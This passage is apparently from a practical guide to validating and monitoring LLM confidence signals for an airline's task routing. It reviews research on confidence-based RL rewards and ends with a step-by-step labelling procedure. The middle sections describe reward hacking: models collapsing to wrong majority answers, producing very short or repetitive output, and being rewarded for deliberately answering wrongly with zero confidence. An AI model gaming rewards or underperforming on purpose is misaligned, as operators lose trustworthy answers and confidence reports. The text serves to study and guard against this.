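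Frequent checks need a stricter statistical test. If the airline runs a separate test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. GLIDE includes a monitor that limits the total chance of a false alarm over any number of checks. It needs about 50 labels per batch. Because it tracks the average over the whole history, a long stable period delays the detection of a new problem. Merad and colleagues suggest using only recent batches to reduce this delay.

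### Training on the signal

Training a model to produce high confidence can destroy the link between confidence and success. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and several methods reward confidence, or matching the model's own majority answer, instead of using correctness labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reported that such training initially worked about as well as training with true labels, but later favoured agreement among the model's answers at the expense of correctness.

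He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same pattern with five rewards based on confidence or agreement. They trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority voting as the reward, test scores at first matched or exceeded those from training with true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while its accuracy and the test scores fell. Careful tuning only delayed the decline, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

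A simple model explains why. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and the reward multiplies its weight by $m$, its new probability after a full update is

$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}.$$

With $m = 2$, a starting probability of 0.40 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. The formula does not use the correct answer, so training strengthens the first majority whether it is right or wrong. In practice, each training step moves the probability only part of the way. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, training changed whether its most probable answer was correct for only three of them. Wrong majorities can be common. Li and Long drew nine answers from GPT-4.1 mini to each problem in MATH-500, and the most common answer was wrong on 28% of the problems.

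Models can also learn shortcuts to a high reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short answers, and rewarding low token entropy led to repetitive text. With majority voting as the reward, a model could in principle get the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Its answers would then agree perfectly, so an agreement threshold set earlier would accept all of them.

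The risk depends on the training setup. He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoided the collapse, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse worsens with larger training sets. *TEMPO* (2026) addresses the problem by periodically using labelled data to recalibrate the model that assigns rewards.

Rewarding confidence is safer when the reward also depends on true correctness, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a reward can still encourage a model to answer wrongly. Suppose the reward for stating confidence $c$ is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives −0.24 on average if it answers honestly with $c = 0.6$. It receives the maximum reward of 0 if it deliberately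 answers wrongly with $c = 0$. Adding 1 for every right answer removes this incentive, because an honest model with success probability $p$ then receives $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$.

Training with a sound reward can still change other confidence signals. For example, token entropy became much less useful in the agents trained to state calibrated confidence. An operator should therefore treat any newly trained model as unchecked, whatever its reward was.

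### A procedure for the airline

1. Write down the model version, the exact prompt, the formula for the signal, the action it will trigger and the highest acceptable error rate among accepted tasks.
2. Before labelling anything, check that the scores are spread out enough to separate the tasks.
3. Use existing labels or a first small sample to choose a threshold. Compare the signal with task category and length on the same tasks.
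4. Draw a fresh random sample from the accepted set. For a 1% target, this means 300 labels if there are no errors, or about 470 to allow for one. Fix the number in advance.
5. Label at least 50 random flagged tasks as well, and weight both groups when calculating the overall error rate and AUROC.
6. Determine each outcome from the records, before any correction by staff, and hide the confidence score from the person doing the labelling.
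7. Calculate the upper limit for the accepted set. If it is above the acceptable rate, raise the threshold and test it on new labels, or keep reviewing all the tasks.
8. After launch, label a small random sample of accepted tasks every week. Use a monitor designed for repeated checks, and watch for changes in the mix of tasks and the spread of scores.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 7 after any change to the model, prompt, tools or kinds of task, and after any training that rewards confidence or agreement.
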